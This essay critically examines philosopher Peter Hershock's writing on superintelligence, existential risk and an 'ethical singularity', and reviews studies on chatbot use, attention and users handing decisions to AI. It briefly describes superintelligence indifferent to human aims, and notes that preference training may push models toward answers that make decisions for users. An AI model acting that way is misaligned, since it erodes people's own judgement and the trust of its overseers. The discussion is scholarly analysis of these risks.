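# Peter D. Hershock on superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk

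## Who Hershock is and what he says about superintelligence

Peter D. Hershock (born 1955) is an American philosopher who draws on Buddhist and other Asian thought to judge new technology. For years he directed the Asian Studies Development Program at the East-West Center, a research and education institution in Honolulu, where he also led an initiative on "humane AI". He is now an adjunct senior fellow there. He wrote *Reinventing the Wheel: A Buddhist Response to the Information Age* (1999) in the early years of the web. *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) is his main book on AI, and *Consciousness Mattering* (2023) sets out the account of mind and karma that he draws on in his later talks about AI.

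Hershock came to AI by way of smartphones and advertising. In Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025), he recalled a 2018 research trip to China on which he encountered the country's early AI systems and "was blown away". He wondered what they would do to the attention economy, the business of turning people's attention, and the data that comes with it, into revenue and influence. That starting point helps explain why he discusses superintelligence only a sentence or a paragraph at a time, usually just before turning to something he finds more pressing.

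In 2020 Hershock considered superintelligence a remote worry, but he now works with people who consider it urgent. In 2025 he helped found the Buddhism & AI Initiative with Chris Scammell, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety start-up Conjecture. According to Religion News Service, the two first connected through the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an open letter condemning the pursuit of superintelligence, and the institute provided the initiative's initial funding.

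### Superintelligence, singularity, existential risk

Three terms in this debate come from outside Hershock's field. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the topic to a wide public. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence fell far behind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Hershock often mentions AGI and superintelligence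 together.

The *technological singularity* is the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control change. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the phrase its present sense in a 1993 essay. Vinge listed several possible routes to it, including a large computer network that might "wake up". Hershock uses the same two words in his descriptions.

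The term *existential risk* comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* quotes his definition, which covers the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or that its prospects of a good future will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". A catastrophe that kills nobody can therefore count if it drastically and permanently destroys those prospects.

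### 2020 to 2022: prudent, and far away

Hershock's fullest early statement on superintelligence is his lecture *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, given in February 2020 at Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions. He mentioned Bostrom, described a point at which machines "go beyond what humans are capable of", and asked what would follow if they acted in their own interest instead of ours. He thought these questions were important and wanted the discussion to continue. He also wanted some precautions in place already, because if superintelligence came, it would come "extraordinarily quickly". But he put general AI "maybe 50 years out, 200 years out, 1,000 years out", and added that nobody knew for certain.

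A minute or so later he said more bluntly, "We shouldn't really be concerned about the artificial super intelligence". This seems to conflict with his earlier remark, but he was speaking from a podium and may have meant only that superintelligence should not be the first concern. He wanted his audience to worry "more immediately and profoundly" about the merging of human and machine intelligence in the service of the values people hold now. He expected that change in 10 or 20 years. Governments and companies were already promising AI that would stay aligned with human values, and Hershock called the promise "misplaced cogency", a good response to the wrong concern.

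The short horizon did not depend on general AI. In the same lecture, Hershock cited a forecast that AI would carry out 47 percent of the core tasks of all jobs by 2045, which he credited to scholars convened under the Obama administration. So he expected narrow systems to spread through working life within a generation, while general intelligence stayed perhaps centuries off. This combination of views was common in 2020. It also makes the order of events in his argument look obvious, since almost all of narrow AI's effects on people would come before superintelligence.

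Hershock reached the figure of 10 or 20 years by analogy with climate change. Humanity burned fossil fuels for some two centuries before discovering that it was changing the climate, and then, he says, failed to act for fifty years because its economic, environmental and political values conflicted. AI works at the speed of electronics, so Hershock expected the same sort of reckoning much sooner. The analogy is a reason to expect it in less than two hundred years, but gives no particular reason to choose 10 or 20 years over 5 or 60.

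Hershock published this view in two papers in 2020. In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, an article for a Buddhist studies journal, he wrote that concern about a technological singularity "is prudent", and a few pages later that the existential threats from AGI were "a long distant worry". He still placed AGI itself nearer to "science fiction fantasy" than to scientific reality. He argued that smart services would transform human experience long before people fell prey to an "errant artificial superintelligence", though he never said that they would not fall prey to it.

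The article also describes a dangerous superintelligence in two different ways. Near the start, Hershock describes it as "either opposed or indifferent to human aims and interests". Later, he describes an AI that "wakes up" and begins to assert interests of its own. Indifference is a much easier condition to meet, because a system could do immense damage in pursuit of some goal without waking up in any sense, and Bostrom's argument requires only that. A reader who has the second description in mind will naturally expect the danger to come later, because nobody knows how to build a machine that wakes up, or whether anyone could.

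Hershock concedes more in *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, a working paper from October 2020. He calls the concern "undoubtedly prudent" and writes that the singularity "might well bring about human obsolescence or extinction". He cites Bostrom's book as representative of the "technologically cautious" and contrasts them with the "technologically hopeful", who think the greatest risk is building AI too slowly. His own subject lies between these positions. It includes abuses of corporate power, badly designed systems, autonomous weapons and insecure networks, and beyond these, slower changes in how people live and choose.

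One passage of the working paper comes closer than the rest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Hershock argues that living things became intelligent under the threat of death, so a sense of risk is part of how they adapt, whereas a learning algorithm risks only being wrong. Until someone builds a general AI that can generate its own values, he says, machines will avoid harm only as far as their makers direct them to, and they will not take new risks into account as they rewrite their own code. He calls this "a serious down-the-line risk to humans". The argument doesn't require that a machine become conscious or malicious, only that it be capable and have nothing at stake. Oddly, he does not extend it to superintelligence, where it would seem to apply most strongly.

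Judging by its plan, the 2021 book seems to have kept the same priorities. It begins with a philosophical introduction and a short history of AI and ends with chapters on data governance and education. The chapter on "a future to avoid" is about total attention capture and control, and no chapter title mentions superintelligence or the singularity.

Theodoor Richard of National Chung Hsing University in Taiwan interviewed Hershock for *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (2022) and brought up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as the popular image of AI's dangers. Hershock answered that both films imagine machines drifting away from human values, with humans facing extinction in the first and captivity in the second. He thought the greater threat was that machines would amplify the conflicts among those values. He used the term "ethical singularity" for the point at which humanity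 can no longer evaluate and revise its conflicting values. He expected it "perhaps ten to twenty years out", which was "still nowhere near the far scientific horizon" of AGI or superintelligence.

### After 2022: from distant worry to evolutionary turn

In January 2025 the Future of Life Institute published Hershock's *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025). He repeats the climate analogy and the timescale, writing that the time in which AI's risks become experienced realities is "likely a matter of one or two decades, not centuries". He does not mention superintelligence, although he was writing for an organisation that campaigns about it. He uses the phrase "existential risk" in a heading on the digital attention economy, whereas in the 2020 working paper it referred to superintelligence. He offers no argument that the attention economy meets Bostrom's definition, and the essay reads as though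 he wanted the seriousness the term conveys more than its exact meaning.

In other recent writing, Hershock relies on a new term, "evolutionary". It appears in the title of *AI, Consciousness, and the Evolutionary Frontier* (2025), an article in the journal *Religions* that opens by acknowledging the successes of reductive science and the "transformative problem-solving potential" of AI. He explains the term most clearly in Buddhistdoor Global's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, an essay for a conference in Taipei. He writes that AI marks "a new evolutionary turn", comparable to the shift from physical to cultural evolution, when language and institutions began to shape human beings far faster than genes could. Hershock thinks the joining of human and machine intelligence has started to reshape people again, by changing what they attend to and want.

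This view rests on Hershock's claim that brains, bodies and their surroundings are "the evolutionary residue of consciousness mattering". He compares them to roads and railways, which exist because people travelled and which then limit where people can travel next. If he is right, intentions causally affect evolution, and people can steer an evolutionary turn. This is why he can describe a risk as also being an opportunity.

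Hershock claims more than his evidence supports. The Buddhistdoor Global essay cites studies in which meditation was associated with a loosening of established neural networks, and others in which people's brain activity synchronized when they collaborated but not when they competed. A physicalist, who holds that mental states are brain states, would expect results like these, so they don't show that consciousness is anything more than the brain. But the historical half of his point, that AI could change human culture as deeply as writing did, doesn't depend on which theory of mind is true.

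In the abstract of his keynote *From Human Evolution to Humane Evolution* (undated, but no earlier than 2023), Hershock lists AGI with climate disruption as an existential risk. He proposes treating both as "incentives" for an ethical shift as large as the evolutionary shift from biology to culture. His firmest wording is in *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?*, a conference abstract from American University. There he calls AI's positive potential undeniable, "as are the existential risks posed by artificial superintelligence", and promises "critically hopeful" reflections on how to turn the risks into opportunities. This abstract is also undated, but it almost certainly dates from 2025 or later, because it describes him as past director of his programme and he was still director in January 2025.

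Hershock probably gave his University of Virginia talk, *AI, Agency, and Alignment*, earlier, since its announcement, also undated, still lists him as director. In it he offered a "middle path", a Buddhist term for avoiding extremes, between the techno-optimists' utopia of frictionless choice and the techno-pessimists' warning of an existential threat. If this order is right, the two abstracts suggest that he moved closer to the pessimists, first treating the existential threat as an extreme view and later calling it "undeniable". However, the order is inferred from his job titles, and abstracts are written to advertise talks. The word "undeniable" also doesn't indicate how large the risk is or when it might materialize.

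Hershock's attitude is clearer in *Is the AI Future Here?*, his report on a forum that the Taiwanese Buddhist charity Tzu Chi held in Hong Kong in 2025. He noted "a general and hopeful sense that AGI is coming (and coming soon)" among the speakers, and did not object to it. He was attracted by their talk of partnership. They compared aligning AI to bringing up children, who learn how to behave from the people around them. He contrasted this view with a "doomsayer scenario" that ends in "extinction or irrelevance", and with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope that humans will merge with machines and leave biology behind. He concluded that the partnership view deserves a wider hearing.

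The comparison to children is appealing, but it is weakest for superintelligence. Children share their parents' biology, depend on them for years, and grow up to have roughly the same abilities. A superintelligence would by definition surpass its teachers in almost everything. Hershock had mixed feelings about what he saw in Hong Kong. He found a demonstration of an AI agent that introduces conference guests to one another "impressive and depressing", and called it a leap toward "human obsolescence". In 2020 he had treated obsolescence as a possible result of the singularity, but now he saw it approaching in an app.

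The Buddhism & AI Initiative's undated essay *AI as Karmic Accelerator* goes a little further, though it draws on Hershock's scholarship and represents the initiative's views as well as his. It classes the danger of advanced agents straying from their users' intentions as an accident risk, a fault in a tool. The main danger it describes is a "gradual disempowerment of humanity", in which people hand over one domain of judgement after another until they can no longer take any of them back. This scenario does not involve extinction by a hostile machine, but the essay lists "our survival" among the things at stake.

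### The dates in late 2026

"Long distant" no longer fits. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* on Digg reported a similar estimate from another DeepMind founder. Both men helped to build a company that is trying to make AGI, and they may well be too optimistic. But even if they are wrong by a decade or more, AGI would still arrive well before about 2070, the earliest date Hershock gave at Harvard.

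These forecasts concern AGI, and superintelligence might take a good while longer. Hershock can't easily use that gap to defend his position, because he called AGI itself a long distant worry and told his Harvard audience that the last stretch would go very fast.

He does not withdraw the 2020 estimate or put a new date on AGI in any of these texts. He used to acknowledge the danger in a sentence and set it aside as remote, but in the keynote abstract he names it among the reasons for a moral transformation of the species. His criticism of alignment has hardly changed. "From a Buddhist perspective, aligning with human interests is the worst thing possible," he told Religion News Service, pointing to Gaza, Ukraine, hunger and domestic violence as evidence of what those interests produce.

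The harder problem is the order in which he expects the dangers to arrive. His estimate of ten to twenty years for the nearer danger meant 2030 to 2040 in the Harvard lecture, 2032 to 2042 in the 2022 conversation, and 2035 to 2045 in January 2025. That danger is still as far off as when he first described it, while superintelligence has come closer. If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive before any of those periods begins. Hershock can fairly reply that he was describing a gradual process that is already well under way. Religion News Service reports his belief that people now live in the AI-driven attention economy he imagined in 2018. But with that reply he gives up the claim that the nearer danger comes "long before" superintelligence. The case for attending to human values first then depends on what AI does to those values, and on whether the damage would still matter once a superintelligence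 existed.

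## His argument that the nearer danger is losing the ability to revise our values

Hershock never numbers the steps of this argument. He gives its fullest version in the October 2020 working paper, where Hershock moves from guns to advertising to the Buddhist analysis of desire in about twenty pages. In order, the steps are these:

1. People can decline to use a tool. They cannot simply leave a technology, because a technology is a system they take part in.
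2. Intelligent technology, his term for the whole system of practices, data, institutions and AI tools, actively amplifies human values and the conflicts among them. It therefore adds structural risks to the risks of accident and misuse.
3. The attention economy rewards companies for predicting people's desires and for producing new ones.
4. Without freedom of attention, the ability to direct and sustain one's own attention, there is no freedom of intention.
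5. Ethics, which he calls "the art of human course correction", needs both freedoms.
6. As machines capture more attention and satisfy more desires, the room for course correction may therefore collapse.

### Tools, technologies and the "squaring" of risk

For Hershock, a tool is an object with a location and a function, and its users keep what he calls "exit rights". A technology is the network of practices and institutions that develops around tools and changes what people do and why. In his view, nobody is outside this network. "We do not build or use technologies," he writes, "we participate in them."

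Hershock uses guns as an example. American gun rights advocates often say that guns don't kill, people do. He calls this a sleight of hand because it shifts attention from weapons technology to the individual weapon. A biometric lock might stop a child from firing a parent's pistol or a thief from using a stolen one, but it would not change the wider effect of weapons technology, which is to make hurting someone from a distance look like a reasonable way to resolve a conflict. That effect extends to violent homes, rival states and people who have never owned a gun.

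Hershock draws too firm a line between tools and technologies. He counts even electricity grids as tools that people can always opt out of, though few city dwellers could do so. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's essay concedes that a tool such as the smartphone can become practically impossible to avoid, and it describes exit rights from technologies as "at best minimal", where Hershock had treated them as absent. On this view, leaving a technology is difficult rather than impossible, and it gets harder as more people keep using it. This is more plausible than Hershock's version and is enough to support his argument.

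Hershock borrows the division into accident, misuse and structural risk from the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. It is an accident when an algorithm learns a bias from skewed data, and misuse when a predatory college uses machine learning to find single mothers and recent veterans who might take out loans. Engineers and regulators can address both. A structural risk remains even when every system works as its makers intended. If schools, employers and lenders all relied on predictions of behaviour, people could be trapped by their own past, or their relatives' past, even if every prediction was accurate.

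Hershock expects these risks to multiply one another, in "an exponential 'squaring'" of the dangers. If AI spread a harmful pattern ten times as widely, and the altered surroundings made each instance ten times as damaging, the harm would grow a hundredfold. Hershock doesn't estimate either factor, and squaring is not exponential growth, so the phrase is best read as a metaphor for compounding harms.

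The gun example also raises a problem for his argument. Guns don't learn, yet by his account they carry a structural risk, so structural risk can't be what sets AI apart. The difference must be that, as he also claims, earlier technologies passively conducted human intentions, while AI systems find new ways to carry them out. He grants that this could do good, because sharper conflicts might push people into more ethical deliberation, but he doubts that it will, given who is paying for the systems and why.

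### Predicaments, karma and the business of wanting

Hershock distinguishes problems from predicaments. A problem arises when the usual means to an end stop working, and people can say in advance what would count as a solution. A predicament is a conflict among our own values, which better means can't solve. People can resolve it only by getting clear about the conflict and committing themselves to different priorities. In his 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, Hershock applies this distinction to AI. The technical "alignment problem" is to make systems deliver what designers and users want, and the "alignment predicament" is that human values conflict. A system that solved the problem perfectly would reproduce that conflict in full.

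Better technology does sometimes ease a predicament, though. Cheap solar power has made the choice between growth and a stable climate less painful without changing anyone's values. Hershock said at Harvard only that no technological fix "will be enough", which is consistent with some fixes helping.

Hershock uses "karma" to mean the way persistently enacted values and intentions shape later experiences and opportunities. His argument doesn't depend on rebirth. In the 2020 journal article, he describes karma as a spiral, with desire as the main example. To get better at satisfying desires, people must also get better at wanting things. Wanting means feeling that something is missing, so people who keep getting better at it must keep feeling a lack, and they never finally want what they get. Similarly, people who practise control keep finding things that need controlling.

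Getting better at wanting might also mean wanting fewer or better things, in which case the spiral does not follow. Hershock allows for this by separating *taṇhā*, the craving that compels, from *chanda*, the desire that drives practice. His Harvard example of a good desire was a teacher's wish to be surpassed by students, and acting on that wish makes the teacher more skilful. So he needs a separate reason to think that AI will strengthen craving in particular.

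That reason is the attention economy. It rests on a point the economist Herbert Simon made in 1971, that plentiful information makes attention scarce. Newspapers and broadcasters gathered mass audiences and sold them to advertisers. In what Hershock calls the Attention Economy 2.0, companies track each user individually, and people do "double duty" as customers and as producers of the data that trains the systems. Large networks also attract more users because they are large, which favours monopoly. In 2020 Hershock cited a figure of 83 percent for Google and Facebook's share of new online advertising revenue. Someone who wants nothing more is worth little to such a business. It does best by satisfying desires quickly and replacing them with new ones, which Hershock calls "desire turnover".

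Some of his evidence is weak. He told the Harvard audience about a friend who left her wedding ring in a hotel, discussed it in a rental car and then saw advertisements for wedding bands. He blamed the car's GPS for listening in, but an online search would explain the advertisements just as well. The incentive he describes exists without such stories, but it is tied to advertising. A company that sells an assistant by subscription earns money as long as customers find it useful, and it might profit from contented people.

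### An assistant that learns what its user wants

One of Hershock's examples at Harvard was Viv, an assistant from the team behind Siri. He imagined telling it to send his mother roses for her seventieth birthday, book the restaurant she likes and order her a car. Viv would identify the restaurant from his emails and her Facebook posts. Suppose a son keeps using an assistant like this for some years.

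He could delete the assistant, but his brothers now arrange their visits through it and the restaurant takes bookings only through it. He values both being a good son and not being interrupted at work. The assistant has learned this from his behaviour, so it sends the gifts on time and moves his mother's calls to the evening, and then to the weekend. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused anything. But the assistant now settles a conflict that he used to feel, always in the way he settled it before. Its maker earns a commission on whatever he approves, so it suggests a better bouquet, and later a cruise.

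In time he stops thinking about the birthday until a plan for it appears. He approves the plan, which is not quite the same as intending something for his mother. He could still ask whether he has been neglecting her, but he would first have to notice that he might be and keep it in mind for a while, and nothing in his day requires that any more. In a society of such sons, with "synthetically socialized" children, as Hershock calls them, who have never known anything else, the question may stop coming up.

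The effect depends largely on how the assistant is designed. The same assistant could remind the son that he hasn't called in six weeks, or free an hour that he then spends with her. Hershock would welcome such a product, since his 2025 essay asks for systems that support human practices rather than replace them and that foster concentration over distraction. His argument is therefore more about what companies will choose to build and customers will choose to buy than about what AI must do.

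He worries especially that prediction favours the past. He told the Harvard audience that, at 65, he would not want the values he had at 16 still being fed back to him. But a system that tracked his values would have updated as they changed. The harm arises only if serving people so well keeps them from changing. That is an empirical claim, and the working paper asserts it more than it demonstrates it.

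### Two definitions of the ethical singularity

Hershock defines the ethical singularity in two ways on one page of the working paper, as "a point at which the evaluation of value systems assumes infinite value" and as the point at which "the opportunity space for further human course correction collapses". The first definition comes from mathematics, where, as he explained at Harvard, a singularity is a point at which a function becomes infinite. He gave only the second definition when Richard and Hershock spoke in 2022.

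The two definitions conflict if read literally. Under the first, judging our values has never mattered more, but under the second, nobody can do it any longer. They are compatible if the first describes the approach to the singularity and the second its arrival, because an opportunity to change course can matter more as it shrinks and then disappear. If *x* is the remaining opportunity, the importance of using it might grow like 1/*x*, which has no finite value when *x* reaches zero. Hershock specifies no such function, though, and he wavers about what people should do. At Harvard he said that machines would "force our confrontation with" the singularity, which suggests that humanity might come through it, but later in the same lecture he spoke of avoiding it. The collapse is the better definition because only it follows from his premises.

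At a panel that the East-West Center reported in *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021), he described the ethical singularity differently again, as the point at which AI shapes people's moral values instead of reflecting them. This condition is much easier to meet. Parents, schools and advertisers all shape values, and the people they shape can often revise them later.

Hershock's favourite image for the collapse is a black hole. People would have no more chance of escaping their conflicting values than light has of escaping the singularity. However, the point of no return in a black hole is the event horizon, a surface some way outside the singularity at the centre. This correction improves his image, because an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon, just as Hershock expects people to find the bargain a good one "along the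 way". It also makes his claim harder to test, because people past the point of no return might go on debating ethics and believe they could still change course.

Hershock talks more about karma in his later writing, but he had already called the digital economy "a karmic accelerator" in his 2020 lecture. His 2024 essay for Buddhistdoor Global expands the phrase to "consciousness hacking karmic accelerator". The term "karmic singularity" comes from an essay by the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which uses it for the point at which people lose freedom of attention and intention and can no longer resolve their predicaments. This is the same idea as the ethical singularity, but the phrase may not be Hershock's. The essay probably appeared no earlier than August 2025, when, according to Religion News Service, the initiative launched publicly. It has no personal byline and refers to Hershock in the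 third person, whereas his colleague Ryan Stagg signed his post in the same newsletter, *4 Ways I'm Thinking About AI From a Buddhist Perspective*. Hershock belongs to the initiative's core team and may well have written or approved the essay, but it is safer to credit the phrase to the initiative.

### Whether the loss would be total or permanent

Hershock's claim that "Without freedom of attention, there is no freedom of intention" sounds as though attention is either free or not, but in ordinary life it is free to varying degrees. He notes that magicians, religious leaders and young people looking for mates have always captured attention, and at Harvard he offered his own sport jacket as an example. He also concedes that participation in intelligent technology "is not total". He replies that people now live in what the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls an "expository society", and that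 machines exploit their desires deftly enough to make up for this. I don't think stronger desire makes the capture of attention total.

If freedom comes in degrees, his premises support a simpler conclusion, that people will get worse at examining their values as they lose more control of their attention.

A collapse would require each loss to cause another. The karmic spiral could do this, since distracted people are easier to distract further, but the outcome depends on how large each further loss is. If every loss causes another half as large, the total comes to twice the original loss (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2). If every loss causes another at least as large, the losses continue until nothing is left. Hershock gives no reason to expect the second case.

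Freedom of attention also requires more than concentration, since a gambler at a slot machine concentrates hard. Hershock follows Buddhist texts in distinguishing attention caught by the surface appeal of things from attention that someone directs deliberately, in ways that improve relationships. Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, draws on Theravāda and Mahāyāna texts to make a related argument, that people have more than a right to direct their attention as they will. This idea of freedom complicates the claim that intention depends on attention. If attention is free only when someone directs it deliberately and well, good intentions are already part of it. Hershock (2026), in *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, writes that attention "demonstrates what matters to us", which suggests that attention and intention depend on each other.

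The claim that this loss would be permanent is harder to defend, and one objection comes from Buddhism itself. Powell (2026), in *Two Helpful Essays Illuminating Liberal Practice*, summarises the American monk Ṭhānissaro Bhikkhu's view that karma is "a feedback loop, not a verdict". On this view, past and present actions together shape the present, and people can always change how they act now. Hershock similarly writes in the 2025 essay that "we can change our minds". If that is always true, nobody can permanently lose the ability to revise their values. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he compares a life of algorithmic comfort to the Buddhist god realm, whose inhabitants live too long and too pleasantly to face the struggles that awakening requires. But in Buddhist tradition even the gods die and are reborn elsewhere, so the comparison suggests a long delay rather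 than a permanent loss.

Hershock could answer that people keep the chance to revise their values but gradually lose the ability to use it, and that comfort holds them better than force does. Few people rebel against a feed they enjoy, though they do rebel against censors. This answer is hard to reconcile with his account of desire. He told the Harvard audience that people would be "happy campers" in their personalised worlds, and also that they would not want what they got. If they are content, the spiral of craving has stopped, and if they are dissatisfied, they have a motive to question the whole arrangement. His answer works only if their dissatisfaction always leads to another purchase and never to doubts about purchasing, a pattern that can last for years in addiction, although some addicts recover.

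### Strikes, training and an ethical ecosystem

In the AI & Faith interview, Hershock recommended "digital fasting" for individuals and "data strikes" for groups, because nothing can happen without people's willing engagement and AI cannot improve without their data. This advice seems to contradict his claim that nobody can simply leave a technology, but the two may be reconcilable if withdrawal works like a labour strike. A worker who can't afford to quit can still strike alongside others, and strikers usually want better terms, not an end to the job. Hershock does not treat withdrawal as an ideal either. The topics of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Peter Hershock* episode include the problems with "digital asceticism" as well as with digital hedonism.

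A data strike would be hard to organise, because each striker gives up a service that everyone else still uses. It would also do less to AI in general than he implies. He notes in the working paper that machines taught themselves to play unbeatable go, which required no one's personal data. A strike would hurt most where companies need fresh knowledge of particular people's habits, which is mainly in advertising, his target.

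He also presents Buddhist practice as an "attention vaccine" and wants children to learn to be present through meditation, prayer or other means. Training attention takes sustained attention, so the people who most need the training are the least likely to begin. Hershock accepts that individual effort is not enough and that the systems also have to change.

For that larger change he wants an "ethical ecosystem", in which different moral traditions contribute to one another, instead of a single global code. Of his remedies, this one follows most closely from his argument. If we should protect our ability to revise our values, then building one era's morality into machines would be a loss, however good that morality seemed at the time. He cites his own tradition as a warning, because it historically treated women as subordinate to men. Stagg reports that Hershock has proposed replacing the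 term "alignment" with "attunement", which also suggests continuing adjustment.

The biology behind the metaphor is weaker. At Harvard, Hershock said that species "don't compete with each other", which is false. Ecologists have documented many cases of one species driving out another, and ecosystems are full of predators and parasites. He distinguishes diversity from the mere variety of animals in a zoo, but he defines diversity as difference that already contributes to shared flourishing, so he assumes the cooperation he needs to explain. Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons, for example, would still need some way to decide, and in the 2022 conversation he said only that what comes next "will have to be improvised".

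## Evidence on attention, agency and values

Hershock reasons mostly from concepts, but his conclusion depends on how phones, feeds and chatbots affect people. He came closest to offering evidence in April 2026, in *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, an essay for Georgetown University's Berkley Center. He writes there that the attention economy "is morphing into an attachment economy", and supports this with several statistics whose sources he doesn't name.

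### The figures in the 2026 essay

Hershock writes that roughly a third of young American adults turn to AI for help with their personal lives, that one in four use chatbots as friends, and that one in ten use one as a girlfriend or boyfriend. These figures match a Gallup survey that Lira, Folk and colleagues (2026) described in *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI*, a Harvard Business Review article. According to Fortune (2026), the survey covered nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28 and ended in October 2025. TBS Graduates' *Gen Z embraces AI tools, raising concerns about long-term impact* gives the results as 32 percent for personal advice, 23 percent for friendship and 10 percent for romance. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute adds that the 10 percent had romantic exchanges with AI at least once a month.

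So Hershock rounded fairly but left out the context. In the same survey, according to EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work*, 65 percent used AI in place of Google and 52 percent used it for work. Other surveys also suggest that companionship is a minority use. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), a fifth of that age group said they got emotional support from chatbots, while 54 percent used them to search for information. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27 percent of internet-using American adults of all ages used AI for social or emotional purposes, and 31 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all internet-using adults, considered their chatbot a friend.

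The weakest statistic Hershock gives is that the top three uses of generative AI worldwide are companionship and therapy, organising life, and finding purpose. These are the top three entries in a 2025 ranking that the technology analyst Brian Solis discussed on his website. The Gallup and Pew results are hard to reconcile with that order, at least for young Americans, who are supposed to be the keenest on AI companions.

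Hershock also writes that heavier chatbot use correlates with loneliness, less social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. His source is probably a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that measured the same four outcomes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of use but can't show how using a chatbot differs from not using one. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers note that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

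The random assignment made little difference. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who talked about whatever they liked (a coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4), but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent chatting, which the assignment had itself changed, so the comparisons are not purely experimental. Engaging-voice users averaged about six minutes a day and text users about four.

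In the result Hershock reports, people who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users with similar starting scores. But they chose how long to chat, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. Someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. Hershock accurately says "correlate", but the finding gives little support to his idea of an attachment economy, especially since the personal conversations, which ought to create the most attachment, led to slightly less dependence.

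### Attention recovers, if people let it

The evidence on attention is better. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use their computers. One group blocked the internet first while the other waited, and then the groups swapped. Everyone took a five-minute test in which they had to press a key for each picture of a city and not press it for the occasional picture of a mountain.

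Accuracy in the first group rose from 2.75 to 2.91 on d-prime, a score that reflects both wrong presses and missed ones. The waiting group's score barely changed at first, then rose from 2.81 to 3.00 when its turn came. Across both groups, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations of the individual changes. Castelo and colleagues compare this with reversing ten years of age-related decline, but only 58.5 percent of participants improved, when chance alone would give about half. Participants also reported far fewer lapses of attention in daily life, but the waiting group reported somewhat fewer before it had blocked anything, so part of that improvement was probably due to expectation.

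Two weeks after the first group got the internet back, its average score was 2.85, so it had kept well over half of its gain. Its members' screen time had climbed from 161 minutes a day to 265, still below the original 314. If phones had damaged these people's concentration, two weeks was enough to undo some of the damage, which counts against the idea that the loss is irreversible. But the average participant was 32 and had grown up largely before smartphones. The trial can't show whether children who have had a captivating device since infancy, the people Hershock worries about most, would recover as easily.

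Hershock could draw more support from how few people kept the block running. Only 119 of the 467 participants, about a quarter, did so for at least ten of the fourteen days, although the tool was free and 83 percent of the sample had said they were keen to cut down. Those who finished the study had also started with better attention than those who dropped out. Some people surely needed maps or a banking app, and their payment didn't depend on keeping the block on. Still, these results fit a milder version of Hershock's claim, in which people can recover their attention but mostly don't.

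The test measures only part of what Hershock means by freedom of attention. Spotting mountains requires vigilance, but not deciding what deserves attention, so a person could score very well and still let advertisers choose what they look at.

### Handing over decisions

Hershock's account of agency is about choices that people stop making for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. They used an automated tool to flag conversations in which users delegated moral judgements to the AI, handed it decisions or actions that involved their values, or could have been left with false beliefs.

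Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But someone who starts three conversations a day starts more than a thousand a year. Rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships, so the cases probably cluster, and a few users may have many such conversations while most never have one.

Some of the clusters come close to what Hershock fears from an assistant that manages a person's relationships. Users repeatedly asked the AI what to say to someone they were attracted to, sometimes over a hundred exchanges, and apparently sent its words unchanged, following its advice on emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted messages the AI had drafted, writing "It wasn't me" or something similar. These users had noticed a gap between the message and their own values,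 so they could still judge it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This suggests that Hershock's argument need not rest on advertising. AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, and if people prefer answers that make decisions for them, training could push a model toward giving such answers even at a company funded by subscriptions. The share of flagged conversations in user feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who leaves feedback might explain it.

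This evidence has an important limit for Hershock's argument. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations. They define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, judgements and actions, and they point out that it can happen without any loss of underlying capacity, whereas Hershock's claim is about that capacity.

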